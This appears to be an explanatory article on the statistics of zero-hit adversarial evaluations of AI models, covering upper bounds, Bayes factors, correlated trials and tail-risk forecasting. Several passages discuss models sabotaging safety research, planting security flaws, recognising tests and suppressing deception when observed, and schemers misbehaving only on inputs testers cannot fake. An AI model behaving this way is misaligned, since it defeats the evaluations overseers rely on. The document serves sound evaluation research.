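# Interpreting null results in adversarial evaluations of AI models

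## What a null result is and which claims it is used to support

An adversarial evaluation of an AI model is a search for inputs on which the model does something its developers or users do not want, such as giving instructions for a weapon or sabotaging a task. Developers run these evaluations before they release a model, and Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, says regulators have begun to treat the results as their main empirical basis for oversight. Often an evaluation records no instance of the behaviour it looked for, which is called a null result. Concluding from a null result that the model does not have the behaviour is called a clean rejection. Whether a clean rejection is justified depends on facts about the test that a count of zero leaves out.

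In an adversarial evaluation, testers give the model a battery, which is a finite set of test inputs. Each input is a prompt, conversation or environment. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same input can get a harmless output on one run and a harmful one on the next. For that reason, testers sometimes draw several outputs per input. A scorer (a person, a program or another model) decides whether each output counts as the behaviour being tested for, and the testers count the hits.

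The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has run evaluations of this kind to test whether models would sabotage safety research. UK AISI describes one set of 297 scenarios in which the model acts as a research agent inside an AI company. The scenarios varied the motive for the research, its method, and whether it threatened the tested model's continued operation. Language models graded the transcripts, with additional human review. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reported no confirmed instances of research sabotage in an evaluation of four leading models.

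Suppose a developer wants to know whether its coding assistant ever plants a security flaw in a user's code without telling the user. The testers write 520 programming tasks that each give the assistant an opportunity to plant one, and they collect one output per task. A second model reads the outputs, and a person checks whatever it flags. They find no planted flaws. The test's size is realistic, since AdvBench, a widely cited public set of harmful requests, also has 520 prompts.

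### Four claims that rest on the same zero

People make a result like this carry at least four claims, and each takes on an assumption that the weaker ones did not need.

1. The behaviour did not appear in this test. This assumes that the scorer recognises a planted flaw when it reads one.
2. The behaviour is rare on inputs like these. This assumes that the 520 tasks are something like independent draws from a larger stock of similar tasks.
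3. The behaviour is rare in deployment. This assumes that the tasks resemble what users will send, and that the model treats a test and a real request alike.
4. The model does not, or cannot, do it under any condition. This assumes that nothing outside the battery would bring the behaviour out.

Random sampling alone makes the claim about similar inputs harder to support. If the assistant plants a flaw one time in ten on a particular task, a single sample of that task will look clean nine times in ten. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) notes that common benchmark practice implicitly assumes that no failures in three or fewer samples of a prompt means robust behaviour under repeated use. The 520-task evaluation took one sample per task, so it provides weaker evidence about any single task than about the tasks as a group.

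Drawing conclusions about deployment from the test is harder, because more data of the same kind does not help. Kaur makes the general argument that if the harm occurs only on a class of inputs that the test almost never draws but users send almost all the time, the test would be expected to produce zero hits even though the harm rate in deployment can be close to one. For example, the 520 tasks might all be short exercises in a single file, while the assistant misbehaves in large codebases. Without an assumption that links the test and deployment distributions, the null result puts no upper limit on the harm rate in deployment.

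The link can also fail when the tasks are well chosen, since the model may respond to signs that it is being tested. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, classify safety claims by how they are affected when a model behaves differently in tests and in use. A claim that the model can do something under the observed condition still holds. A claim about how common a behaviour is becomes weaker. A claim that the rate lies below some limit can be false even though the test results appeared to meet that limit, and the risk is greatest for behaviour that a model might suppress under observation, such as deception. Nearly all the claims people want a null result to support are about frequency or a limit. UK AISI accordingly qualified its finding of no sabotage with the caveat that models, when prompted, could still reliably distinguish its alignment evaluations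 from ordinary deployment data.

The claim about every condition came up earlier in software testing. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1970) remarked that testing a program can reveal bugs but can never show that there are none. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that he allowed two exceptions: a tester can try every input of a function that has finitely many, and a test proves the absence of bugs for the inputs it covered. Neither exception helps much with a language model, because it has far too many possible inputs to try, and its outputs vary from run to run, so a test may not settle even the input it covered. The tester has to worry about a trigger condition, which is whatever must be true of the input or context for the behaviour to appear. It may be a fixed string of characters or a kind of situation.

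A model can also pass a safety test because it is too inept to do the unsafe thing. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) examined AI agents that operate phones, and counted separately the cases in which the agent failed to do anything useful. On a subset of 200 cases, taking away the agents' screenshots cut the average share of unsafe actions from 13.0% to 4.1%, but raised the share of cases in which they did nothing useful from 35.3% to 77.0%. Someone who saw only the fall in unsafe actions would have called it a safety gain, but the agents had not become more careful, and the gain would presumably disappear once they could see the screen again. For the same reason, it matters whether the coding assistant wrote sound, working code on its 520 tasks or programs that do not run, since both give zero hits.

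### Why finding and not finding are unequal

If the assistant plants a flaw and does so again when the run is repeated, the claim that it never plants flaws is false, however many other runs are clean. It hardly matters how the testers found the input or how many others they tried first.

A null result is only as strong as the test's chance of producing a hit if the behaviour was there. That chance depends on the elicitation rate, the probability that a stated procedure produces the behaviour in one trial on a given model. For example, 520 tasks with no room for a security flaw would give zero hits even on a model that inserts flaws whenever it can.

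Kaur works this out for claims about capability. Suppose that a procedure raises a false alarm with probability ε on a model that cannot produce the harmful output. A reproduced finding then favours "can" over "cannot" by a factor of 1/ε, or 100 if ε is 1 in 100. This assumes that a capable model is nearly certain to yield the finding. If a capable model would produce the output only very rarely, a null result barely favours either side. Kaur says that this holds for any number of prompts, but it holds only when there are too few prompts to make the output likely.

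Hits are also limited as evidence, because a reproduced hit proves that the behaviour occurs on that input but may not show why. Redwood Research's *Behavioral red-teaming is unlikely to produce clear, strong evidence* considers tests for scheming, meaning that a model intentionally tries to subvert the safety measures around it. Current models are not very robust to hostile inputs, so a hard enough search will probably make a model behave badly whether or not it is scheming. A security flaw in code the model wrote might also be an honest error, and the testers may have no way to tell.

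The inequality also applies only to claims about existence. When the dispute is over rates, a clean result can be the stronger evidence. Kaur compares a harm rate of 1% with one of 0.5% on 520 prompts and finds that zero harmful outputs are 1.4 times as much evidence for the lower rate, on a logarithmic scale, as exactly one. The higher rate predicts about five harmful outputs, so a single one also favours the lower rate, but less strongly than none. Both rates are above zero, so this comparison does not test whether the behaviour exists.

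### When absence of evidence is evidence of absence

The standard warning against treating a null result as a clean rejection comes from medicine. Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, objected to calling a clinical trial "negative" when it found no statistically significant difference between treatments. One of their examples compared two treatments for bleeding veins in 100 patients, although a reported calculation had called for 1,800. If the difference that doctors cared about had existed, the trial had a 5% chance of detecting it. The investigators nonetheless concluded that the treatments were equally effective, even though the confidence interval allowed cure rates to differ by up to 20 percentage points.

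Mistakes of this kind can cause harm. Altman and Bland also describe 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after a heart attack. Only five showed a significant effect, and the weak individual results long delayed recognition of the treatment, although the pooled trials showed a 22% reduction in mortality. The parallel with AI testing is imperfect, because researchers could add up the deaths in those trials, whereas pooling several batteries with zero hits still gives zero. Nine years later, *Confidence intervals illuminate absence of evidence* (Altman and Bland, 2004) described another case, in which a paper had declared an operation for children's ear infections ineffective even though its confidence interval included an 18% absolute reduction in risk.

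Taken literally, however, the slogan is false. To see why, write the belief that the model has the behaviour as odds. The prior odds are the probability that the behaviour is present divided by the probability that it is absent, before the test. A result changes them by multiplication:

odds after the test = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio of a result is its probability if the behaviour is present divided by its probability if the behaviour is absent. If a hit would be evidence of presence, then hits are more probable when the behaviour is present than when it is absent. The probabilities of getting a hit and getting none sum to 1 in each case, so a null result is less probable when the behaviour is present. Its likelihood ratio is therefore below 1, which makes it evidence of absence. The only exception is a test on which hits are no more probable with the behaviour than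 without it, and there would have been no good reason to run that test.

The slogan does have a point about how much evidence a null result provides. Suppose the prior probability that the coding assistant has the behaviour is 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and that a model without the behaviour never produces a hit. How much the null result changes that probability then depends only on the chance that the whole battery would catch the behaviour if it were present. The Bayes factor for absence, which is the inverse of the likelihood ratio, is the factor by which the null result multiplies the odds of absence.

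| Chance of at least one hit if the behaviour is present | Likelihood ratio of a null result | Bayes factor for absence | Probability of the behaviour after a null result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | 1.05 | 19% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 2 | 11% |
| 90% | 0.10 | 10 | 2.4% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 20 | 1.2% |

All four rows describe the same observation, zero hits in 520. With a 5% chance of detection, as in the trial of 100 patients, the test was scarcely worth running, but with a 95% chance, the result would change most people's minds.

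The 20% prior comes from an essay by Redwood Research, which estimates that a developer starting from that prior would need a Bayes factor of about 20 to deploy a model without worrying about scheming. Even a method that gives the right answer 90% of the time yields a factor of only 9. The essay considers a factor of 2 plausible for this kind of testing and a factor of 10 very hard to reach, because a capable schemer could misbehave only on inputs that no tester could have faked, or only on a tiny, arbitrary share of all inputs. These figures are judgements about future models, and nobody has measured them.

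A defender of the slogan has a stronger argument, which is that the chance of detection, in the left-hand column of the table, is usually a guess. An optimist and a pessimist can look at the same 520 clean outputs, assume detection chances of 95% and 5%, and both do the arithmetic correctly. The null result can't settle their disagreement until someone measures the chance of detection. One way to try is to build a model organism, a model deliberately trained to have a known hidden behaviour, and see how often the test catches it. Redwood Research doubts that anyone could extrapolate from such models to real schemers with enough confidence. The extrapolation seems less difficult for behaviours that a model has no reason to hide.

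Altman and Bland advise anyone who hears that there is "no evidence" of some harm to ask first whether there is any information at all. For the coding assistant there is some, and how much depends on the answers to these questions:

1. With zero hits in this many trials, how high could the rate on similar inputs still be?
2. How many failures would that rate bring once the model handles requests by the million?
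3. Which trigger conditions did the battery present, and which did it leave out?
4. Has anyone put a model known to have the behaviour through the same test, and how often did the test find it?
5. Could the model tell that it was under test, and did it act differently as a result?
6. If the claim is about the model's internal workings, is the feature really missing, or did the tool fail to pick it up?
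7. What would a claim of internal absence have to survive before anyone could state it, and in what words?
8. Does the published account contain enough for an outsider to check the answers?

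## Calculating what zero hits in a given number of trials shows

The coding assistant planted no security flaw in 520 tasks, and its developer wants to know how high the true rate on such tasks could still be. The usual error bar can't show this. It comes from the standard error, √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where n is the number of trials and p̂ is the share of them that produced a hit. With no hits, p̂ and the standard error are both zero, so a report would give the rate as 0% ± 0%, which wrongly implies that 520 tasks are enough to establish the rate exactly. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) explains that the method relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which describes averages over large samples. In its simulations with 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time.

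### The exact upper bound and the rule of three

Suppose that the assistant plants a flaw with probability p on each task, and that what it does on one task is independent of what it does on the others. It gets through one task cleanly with probability 1 − p, and through all n tasks with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean run would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

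*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives this formula for small drug trials in which no patient has a side effect. The formula is the zero-hit case of the Clopper-Pearson interval, which uses exact binomial probabilities. The bound is 0.57%, or one task in 174, for 520 clean tasks and 0.14%, or one in 701, for 2,100 clean tasks.

The equation can be solved approximately without a calculator. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, and ln 0.05 is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This is the rule of three, and for 520 tasks it gives 0.58%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it for samples larger than 30, at a time when surgeons were reporting series of operations without any deaths or complications.

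The 95% describes the reliability of the method, not the probability that this assistant's rate is below 0.57%. If the true rate were above 0.57%, fewer than one battery in 20 of this size would produce no hits, so a tester who always calculates the bound this way will seldom set it too low. At 99% confidence, the bound for the same result rises to 0.88%. A two-sided 95% interval, which allows 2.5% for error at each end, has an upper limit of 0.71%. Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval because Clopper-Pearson intervals tend to be wider than necessary. For zero hits in 520, the two-sided Wilson limit is nearly the same, at 0.73%.

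The bound is an upper limit and should not be quoted as an estimate. Drug-safety staff use the rule of three to assign a frequency to side effects that never appeared in trials, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that this can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is.

People can also err in the other direction, by applying the bound to more than the test covered. If only 40 of the 520 tasks involve encryption, the bound for encryption tasks alone is 7.2%. The bound also applies only to flaws that the scorer can recognise. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers who see the phrase "no serious adverse effects were seen" to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. If a scorer recognises only half of all planted flaws, the bound on the true rate doubles to about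 1.15%.

### How often an unsafe model would pass

The expression (1 − p)^n also gives the chance that a model with a known rate of misbehavior would pass the test. An assistant that plants a flaw in 1% of tasks has a 0.5% chance of completing 520 tasks without planting one. At a rate of one in 1,000 the chance is 59.4%, and at one in 10,000 it is 94.9%. With 2,100 tasks, the chance falls to 12.2% at one in 1,000, but only to 81.1% at one in 10,000.

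The same equation gives the number of trials a test needs. Carter and Woolson describe a cancer drug that permanently damages the hearing of up to 31% of patients, and ask how many patients a pilot study of a protective treatment would need. If seven patients take the treatment and all seven keep their hearing, the investigators can be 90% confident that the rate of hearing loss with the treatment is below 31%. For the coding assistant, a developer who wants at most a 5% chance of passing a model with a 1% flaw rate needs 299 tasks. The number of tasks rises about tenfold each time the flaw rate falls tenfold, to 2,995 for a rate of one in 1,000 and 29,956 for one in 10,000.

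Kaur calls the chance of a clean pass the false-certification probability. This name is easy to misread as the share of certified models that are unsafe, which also depends on how many unsafe models are tested and how often acceptable models pass.

### From a bound to a change of belief

To find how far a clean run should change anyone's mind, a tester has to compare two hypotheses. Let p1 be a rate that would count as an elevated risk and p0 a rate that would be acceptable. A clean run has probability (1 − p1)^n under the first hypothesis and (1 − p0)^n under the second, so its likelihood ratio is

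[(1 − p1)/(1 − p0)]^n

Kaur bases her whole analysis on this expression. She claims no new mathematics in her paper, a single-author preprint from July 2026. The underlying bound goes back to a 1983 article by James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Kaur adds a way to calculate, before running an evaluation, which claims a clean result would support.

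She sets p0 at half of p1 because she says a 50% reduction is the improvement safety reports claim most often. Solving for n then gives the number of clean trials that would shift the odds by a chosen factor. She arranges the answers as a "claims ladder", in which stronger claims need more trials.

| Claim | p1 = 1% | p1 = 0.1% | p1 = 0.01% | p1 = 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bound on the rate | any n | any n | any n | any n |
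| Odds shift twofold towards safety | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| At most a 5% chance that a model at rate p1 passes | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Odds shift tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Odds shift a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

A clean run on 520 prompts therefore supports a tenfold shift if the tester is worried about a rate of 1%. If the tester is worried about a rate of one in 10,000, the run supports only the upper bound of one in 174. Kaur argues that a laboratory should publish that bound instead of saying that it observed no harmful outputs. The rates at the head of the columns are hypotheses that the tester chooses, and a clean run does not show which column applies.

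How large a shift is enough depends on what the two possible errors cost. Let L be the cost of deploying an unsafe model divided by the cost of delaying an acceptable one for nothing. Deployment is the better choice when the odds of elevated risk after the test are no higher than 1/L. Those odds are the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, so the tester needs

likelihood ratio ≤ 1/(L × prior odds)

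If a regulator considers an unsafe deployment 100 times as bad as a delay and starts from even odds, the odds must shift by a factor of 100. That takes 915 clean trials at a hit rate of 1%, which is feasible, and 92,097 at a rate of one in 10,000, which is far more than any public test suite in Kaur's comparison contains. A regulator who starts from the previous section's 20% prior (odds of 1 to 4) and keeps the same 100-to-1 ratio needs a factor of only 25. Redwood Research asks for a factor of 20 from that prior, which amounts to treating an unsafe deployment as 80 times as bad as a delay.

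The formula can also be used to calculate how much a fixed budget can show. Kaur defines the evidential ceiling of an evaluation as the largest factor by which a single result could shift the odds under that budget. With a fixed set of prompts, the strongest possible evidence of safety is zero hits. If the elevated rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, zero hits in 100,000 independent trials would shift the odds by less than a factor of two. Kaur does not claim that the rate for any particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, is that low, because the rates are disputed and mostly unmeasured. If one is, she recommends that developers stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other evidence.

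A stricter scorer that also flags borderline outputs makes hits more common under both hypotheses, so a smaller battery may be able to separate them. A clean result then concerns a broader behaviour, which could include writing an ambiguous comment in a program as well as planting a flaw. Kaur also leaves open whether testers who adapt their attacks to the model's answers could do better than her formula allows, and she names this as the result that would change her boundary.

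### How much depends on the chosen hypotheses

Kaur's choice of p0, the acceptable rate, affects the figures a great deal. For 520 prompts and an elevated rate of one in 1,000, the likelihood ratio is 0.77 if the acceptable rate is half the elevated rate and 0.59 if it is zero. Both ratios are weak evidence. At an elevated rate of 1%, the choice matters much more, as the Bayes factors for absence show.

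| Elevated rate p1 | Acceptable rate is 90% of p1 | Acceptable rate is half of p1 | Acceptable rate is zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.7 | 13.7 | 186 |
| 0.1% | 1.05 | 1.3 | 1.7 |

A developer who needs a factor of 25 would hold the coding assistant back under Kaur's definition of acceptable, which requires 639 clean tasks. If acceptable means that the assistant never plants a flaw, 321 would have been enough, and the developer could go ahead. For deliberate sabotage, "never" seems to me closer to what people mean by acceptable, but for a behaviour like giving mildly harmful advice, tolerating some rate is more realistic.

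 For the rest of this comparison, it helps to keep both readings in view.

Using two fixed rates is a simplification, because most people's beliefs are spread over many possible rates. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) includes that spread in the calculation. Its example, taken from Hanley and Lippman-Hand, compares a new radiology contrast agent with a long-used one that causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. None of the 167 patients given the new agent had such a reaction. The rule of three puts the upper limit on the new agent's risk at 1.8%, twelve times the old agent's known risk. The paper instead starts from a belief centred on the old agent's risk, with a 95% chance that the new agent's risk is below 0.75%. After the 167 patients without a reaction, the paper's 95% upper limit is 0.11%.

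Starting from a belief meant to express ignorance does not avoid the problem, because there are several standard ways to express it. For 520 clean tasks, treating every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely gives a 95% limit of 0.57%, almost the same as the exact bound, while the Jeffreys prior gives about 0.37%. The two would nearly agree if there were many hits, but with none, the choice of starting belief visibly changes the answer. A developer could use the record of an earlier version of the assistant as radiologists would use the old agent's, if there is good reason to think the two versions are alike.

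Winkler and colleagues also warn that a bound that seems cautious can lead to a risky decision. The newborn daughter of one of them tested positive in a screening programme that had until then returned about 13,000 correct negatives. Her chance of having the disorder was 1.8% if the rule-of-three limit was used as the test's false-alarm rate, but 5.3% if the average of their full distribution was used. The high limit on false alarms had made her positive result look less serious than it was. Testers could make the same mistake with a scorer that has never raised a false alarm. If they assume the highest false-alarm rate consistent with its record, they may dismiss a real hit as a false alarm.

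### When a clean result outweighs a failure

The choice of hypotheses also determines how a clean run compares with a run that has one hit. If each trial has probability p of a hit, the chance of exactly one hit in n trials is n × p × (1 − p)^(n − 1). When the acceptable rate is half the elevated one, the likelihood ratio (elevated to acceptable) for a single hit is almost exactly twice that for a clean run. The two results shift the odds by the same factor in opposite directions when the ratio is about 0.71 for a clean run and about 1.41 for a single hit.

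Kaur's crossing rate is the elevated rate at which a single hit and a clean run are equally strong evidence. With her hypotheses it is about 0.69/n, where n is the number of prompts, or 0.13% for 520 prompts. Below this rate, a single hit is stronger evidence than a clean run. For example, with 520 prompts and an elevated rate of 0.1%, one hit raises the odds of elevated risk by a factor of 1.54, while a clean run lowers them by a factor of 1.3. Above the crossing rate, a clean run is stronger, as in the comparison of 1% with 0.5% in the previous section. The crossing rate falls as n grows, so with a larger battery a clean run is the stronger result over a wider range of elevated rates.

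Kaur describes the clean result as outweighing a failure, but for most of that range both results favour the lower rate. With 520 prompts, a single hit is no evidence either way at 0.27%, which is twice the crossing rate. Above 0.27%, a single hit favours the lower rate, because we would expect more than one hit at the higher rate. A clean run counts for safety more strongly than a failure counts against it only between 0.13% and 0.27%.

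The finding also does not hold if the acceptable rate is zero, since one confirmed flaw is then enough to exceed it. Kaur's result is therefore useful for harms that a developer will tolerate at some low rate, but it gives no reason to discount a confirmed case of sabotage.

### Eight evaluation suites compared

Kaur applies these calculations to eight widely used evaluation suites. She first asks whether each could show that one model has half the harm rate of another. The chance of detecting such a difference is the test's power, which she estimates by simulating 8,000 pairs of runs for each combination of rates and suite size. If the two rates are 1% and 0.5%, power ranges from 14.9% for XSTest, with 250 prompts, to 59.3% for SafetyBench, with 2,100. AdvBench reaches 22.6%, and HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, reaches 18.7%. Reaching 80%, a common target, would take about 3,679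 prompts per model. If the rates are 8% and 4%, four of the eight suites reach that target.

Bounding one model's harm rate takes fewer prompts than comparing two models, so a suite can be large enough to put a useful limit on a model's rate but too small to show that the model is safer than its predecessor. A model with a 1% harm rate has less than a 5% chance of producing no hits in 299 prompts, and seven of the eight suites have at least that many. None has the 2,995 prompts needed to meet the same standard for a 0.1% harm rate. A model with that rate would produce no hits on StrongREJECT, which has 313 prompts, 73.1% of the time.

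These figures are a poor measure of the suites' quality, because Kaur uses only the number of prompts in each suite and assumes the same harm rates for all of them, guided by published estimates. Any two suites of equal size would get equal scores, even if one contained far better attacks. The suites also measure different things. XSTest's 250 prompts are safe requests, which test whether a model refuses too much, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions about safety. Kaur acknowledges both limits but defends the common scale by noting that people cite all eight suites to support the same kind of deployment claim. Her broad conclusion, that suites of this size are adequate at a harm rate of 1% and far too small at one in 10,000, follows from the arithmetic and would hold if the assumed rates changed moderately, though the individual percentages would change.

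### When trials are not independent

All of these calculations treat the results of the 520 tasks as independent. Testers seldom write that many unrelated tasks. They might write 52 scenarios and produce ten paraphrases of each, and an assistant that writes sound code for one version will probably do so for the other nine. Kaur found that prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench resemble one another more than three times as closely as they resemble real user queries. Similar wording is a reason not to assume that a model's outputs are independent, though it does not prove that they are correlated.

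Correlation between related questions can greatly increase the standard error on capability tests. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculated standard errors for Anthropic models with and without an allowance for related questions. The allowance made the standard error 3.05 times as large on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, and 1.88 times as large on MGSM, which puts the same mathematics problems in several languages. On RACE-H, a reading test with a similar structure to DROP, it was only 1.10 times as large, so one cannot tell from a test's structure how strongly its outcomes are correlated.

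The standard correction divides the sample size by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of tasks in each family and ρ measures how strongly outcomes within a family are correlated, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are always the same. With ten tasks per family and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, so the effective sample size is 520 / 1.9, or about 274.

Kaur advises against putting the effective sample size of 274 into the formula for the exact bound. The Clopper-Pearson interval applies to a whole number of independent trials, and an effective sample size is neither a whole number nor a count of real trials. The design effect describes how much correlation increases the variance of an average, but the bound depends on the probability of getting no hits, which correlation changes by a different amount.

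The beta-binomial model calculates that probability directly. It gives each family its own failure rate, drawn from a distribution whose spread depends on ρ. For 52 families of ten tasks and no hits, the two methods give these 95% upper bounds:

| ρ | Effective sample size | Bound from the effective sample size | Bound from the beta-binomial model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 520 | 0.57% | 0.57% |
| 0.1 | 274 | 1.09% | 0.82% |
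| 0.5 | 95 | 3.1% | 2.0% |
| 1 | 52 | 5.6% | 5.6% |

The shortcut gives bounds that are too high in the middle rows, but both methods show that the bound that assumes independent tasks is too low. Correlation also weakens the claims ladder. With ρ = 0.1 under both hypotheses, the Bayes factor comparing 1% with 0.5% falls from 13.7 to about 6, so the 520 tasks no longer support a tenfold shift in the odds.

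A clean run also gives no direct estimate of ρ, because when every outcome is the same, there is no variation to divide between families and individual tasks. Miller's correction fails for the same reason. It sums products of deviations from the average score, and with no hits every deviation is zero. Testers have to estimate ρ from other data, such as results from an earlier version of the assistant that did plant flaws, or from a model known to have the behaviour.

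Bowyer and colleagues handle an unknown correlation by assuming a range of plausible values and averaging over it. In their simulations of related questions, this was the only method they tried whose intervals had the right reliability at every sample size. Their default range is centred on a setting equivalent to ρ = 0.5, a strong correlation. When there are no hits, the assumed range strongly affects the bound, so a tester should try other ranges and publish the assumption with the result.

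Repeated samples of one task are correlated too. If the developer drew five outputs for each of the 520 tasks and counted 2,600 independent trials, the bound would fall to 0.12%. That would be justified only if every task had the same chance of producing a flaw. If instead some tasks always produced one and the rest never did, the extra samples would add no information and the bound would stay at 0.57%. Miller shows that resampling reduces only the randomness within each question, not the differences between questions. He also advises against lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to get steadier scores. Doing so changes the model's behaviour, and a flaw that appears in one output out of ten could disappear from the test but remain in the product.

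Kaur gives a published example of confusion between the two counts. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported that four of 328 prompts had drawn a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. The testers had scored 1,640 responses, five per prompt, but the card reported harmful cases by prompt. The 95% interval for the share of prompts runs from 0.33% to 3.09%. Users receive individual responses, but the share of responses that were harmful can't be calculated from the published figures. According to the card, about half of the samples for one of the four prompts were affected, so it would not have been safe to assume that a prompt's responses were all alike or that they were independent of one another.

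The count can be wrong by a larger factor when a person attacks the model interactively. In Kaur's analysis, an expert who makes 100 attempts, adjusting each based on the last, has run one trial. A second trial requires starting again with a different operator or a fresh random seed and carrying nothing over. Each such trial may provide much stronger evidence than a fixed prompt, depending on its elicitation rate, which testers can measure on a model known to have the behaviour. But if all 100 attempts fail, entering them into the formula as 100 independent trials gives a bound of 3%, while entering them as one trial gives 95%.

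## Estimating failures at deployment scale when the test found none

If the coding assistant plants a flaw in one task out of every 100,000, it has a 99.5% chance of planting none in the 520-task battery. When users send it a million similar tasks, it will plant about ten flaws. The zero-hit upper bound of 0.57% is little help here because it allows for about 5,700 flaws in a million tasks. As with the repeated samples in the previous section, drawing more outputs per task can help only if the flaws come from a small chance on many tasks, not from a rare kind of task that the battery left out.

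Repeated sampling has found failures on inputs that at first looked safe. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent the harmful requests in StrongREJECT to five safety-trained models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave one output per request, always choosing the most probable next word, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful answer. With 10,000 random samples per request, 74.0% got at least one. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Some of these apparent failures may be scoring errors, since a scorer that wrongly flags one harmless output in 10,000 would flag at least one output for 63% of requests even if every output were harmless.

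### Forecasting from the ten riskiest queries

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), written by a team mostly at Anthropic, uses the differences between apparently clean inputs to forecast what will happen with a larger number of inputs. It defines a query's elicitation probability as the probability that the query produces the behaviour when sent once, which is the elicitation rate of a procedure that sends only that query. The method has five steps.

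1. Draw m test queries from the same distribution as the queries that users will send, and estimate the elicitation probability p of each.
2. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). Higher scores mean that the query comes closer to producing the behaviour.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, estimate S, the share of all queries that would score higher. The usual estimate for the i-th highest of m scores is i/(m + 1).
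4. Fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, to these ten points.
5. To forecast the riskiest of n queries, find the score at which the line gives S = 1/n, and convert it back to a probability with p = e^(−e^(−ψ)).

The straight line comes from extreme value theory. For many distributions, the largest value in a big sample approximately follows a Gumbel distribution, and ln S is then close to a straight line at high scores. Jones and colleagues argue only by analogy that elicitation scores have such a distribution, so the case for the method depends on how accurate its forecasts are.

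They forecast three quantities:

- Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the n queries.
- Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 10%.
- Aggregate risk is the probability that at least one query produces the behaviour when the model answers each of the n queries once. It equals 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

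Suppose the developer of the coding assistant measures the elicitation probability of all 520 tasks. The riskiest task has a probability of one in 1,000 (10⁻³) and the tenth riskiest has one in 100,000 (10⁻⁵), with the ten scores on a straight line. A battery like this, with one output per task, would come back clean about 99.8% of the time. Going from the tenth task to the first makes S ten times smaller and shrinks the exponent from 5 to 3, which is a factor of 0.6. Because of the double logarithm in the score, a straight line means that the exponent shrinks by the same factor each time the number of tasks grows tenfold. With ten times as many tasks, the exponent for the riskiest one is therefore 1.8, a probability of 1.6%. Extending the line further gives these forecasts:

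| Tasks in deployment | Worst-query risk | Expected number of tasks with a probability above 10% | Expected number of flaws | Aggregate risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.8% | 0.14 | 0.17 | 15% |
| 100,000 | 12% | 1.4 | 1.7 | 81% |
| 1,000,000 | 27% | 14 | 17 | over 99.99% |

In every row, the behaviour frequency at the 10% threshold is one task in 74,000. Small probabilities add up over many tasks, so aggregate risk reaches 81% even though the riskiest task has only a 12% chance of producing a flaw.

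### The cost of measuring small probabilities

The example assumes the developer can measure a probability of one in 100,000. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one flaw at that rate, the developer would need about 300,000 outputs from the task, or 156 million for the whole battery.

Jones and colleagues mostly avoided this computation by choosing one harmful sentence for each topic and calculating the probability that the model would produce exactly that sentence. This takes a single pass through the model, but it leaves out every other wording of the same information. They also suggest that evaluators stop sampling responses to queries that are unlikely to end up among the ten riskiest.

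Angell and colleagues replaced the fixed sentence with importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activity to make harmful outputs more common, then sampled from the altered model. To correct for the alteration, they weighted each harmful output by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Their estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. The method requires access to the model's weights, which outside testers of a commercial model seldom have.

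Importance sampling can also miss failures. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains that if the altered model rarely produces some of the failures that the original can produce, the estimate can vary wildly or collapse. The developer might then get a very low estimate for a task on which the assistant does plant flaws, because the altered version plants them differently.

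### How accurate the forecasts were

To test their forecasts of misuse, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 topics, all seeking information about dangerous chemical or biological substances. They divided the queries into test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and simulated deployments of 10,000 to 90,000 queries, then compared the forecast worst-query risk with the actual one. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. For comparison, they also made forecasts with what they call the log-normal method, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

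| Worst-query risk, misuse queries | Line through the top ten | Log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

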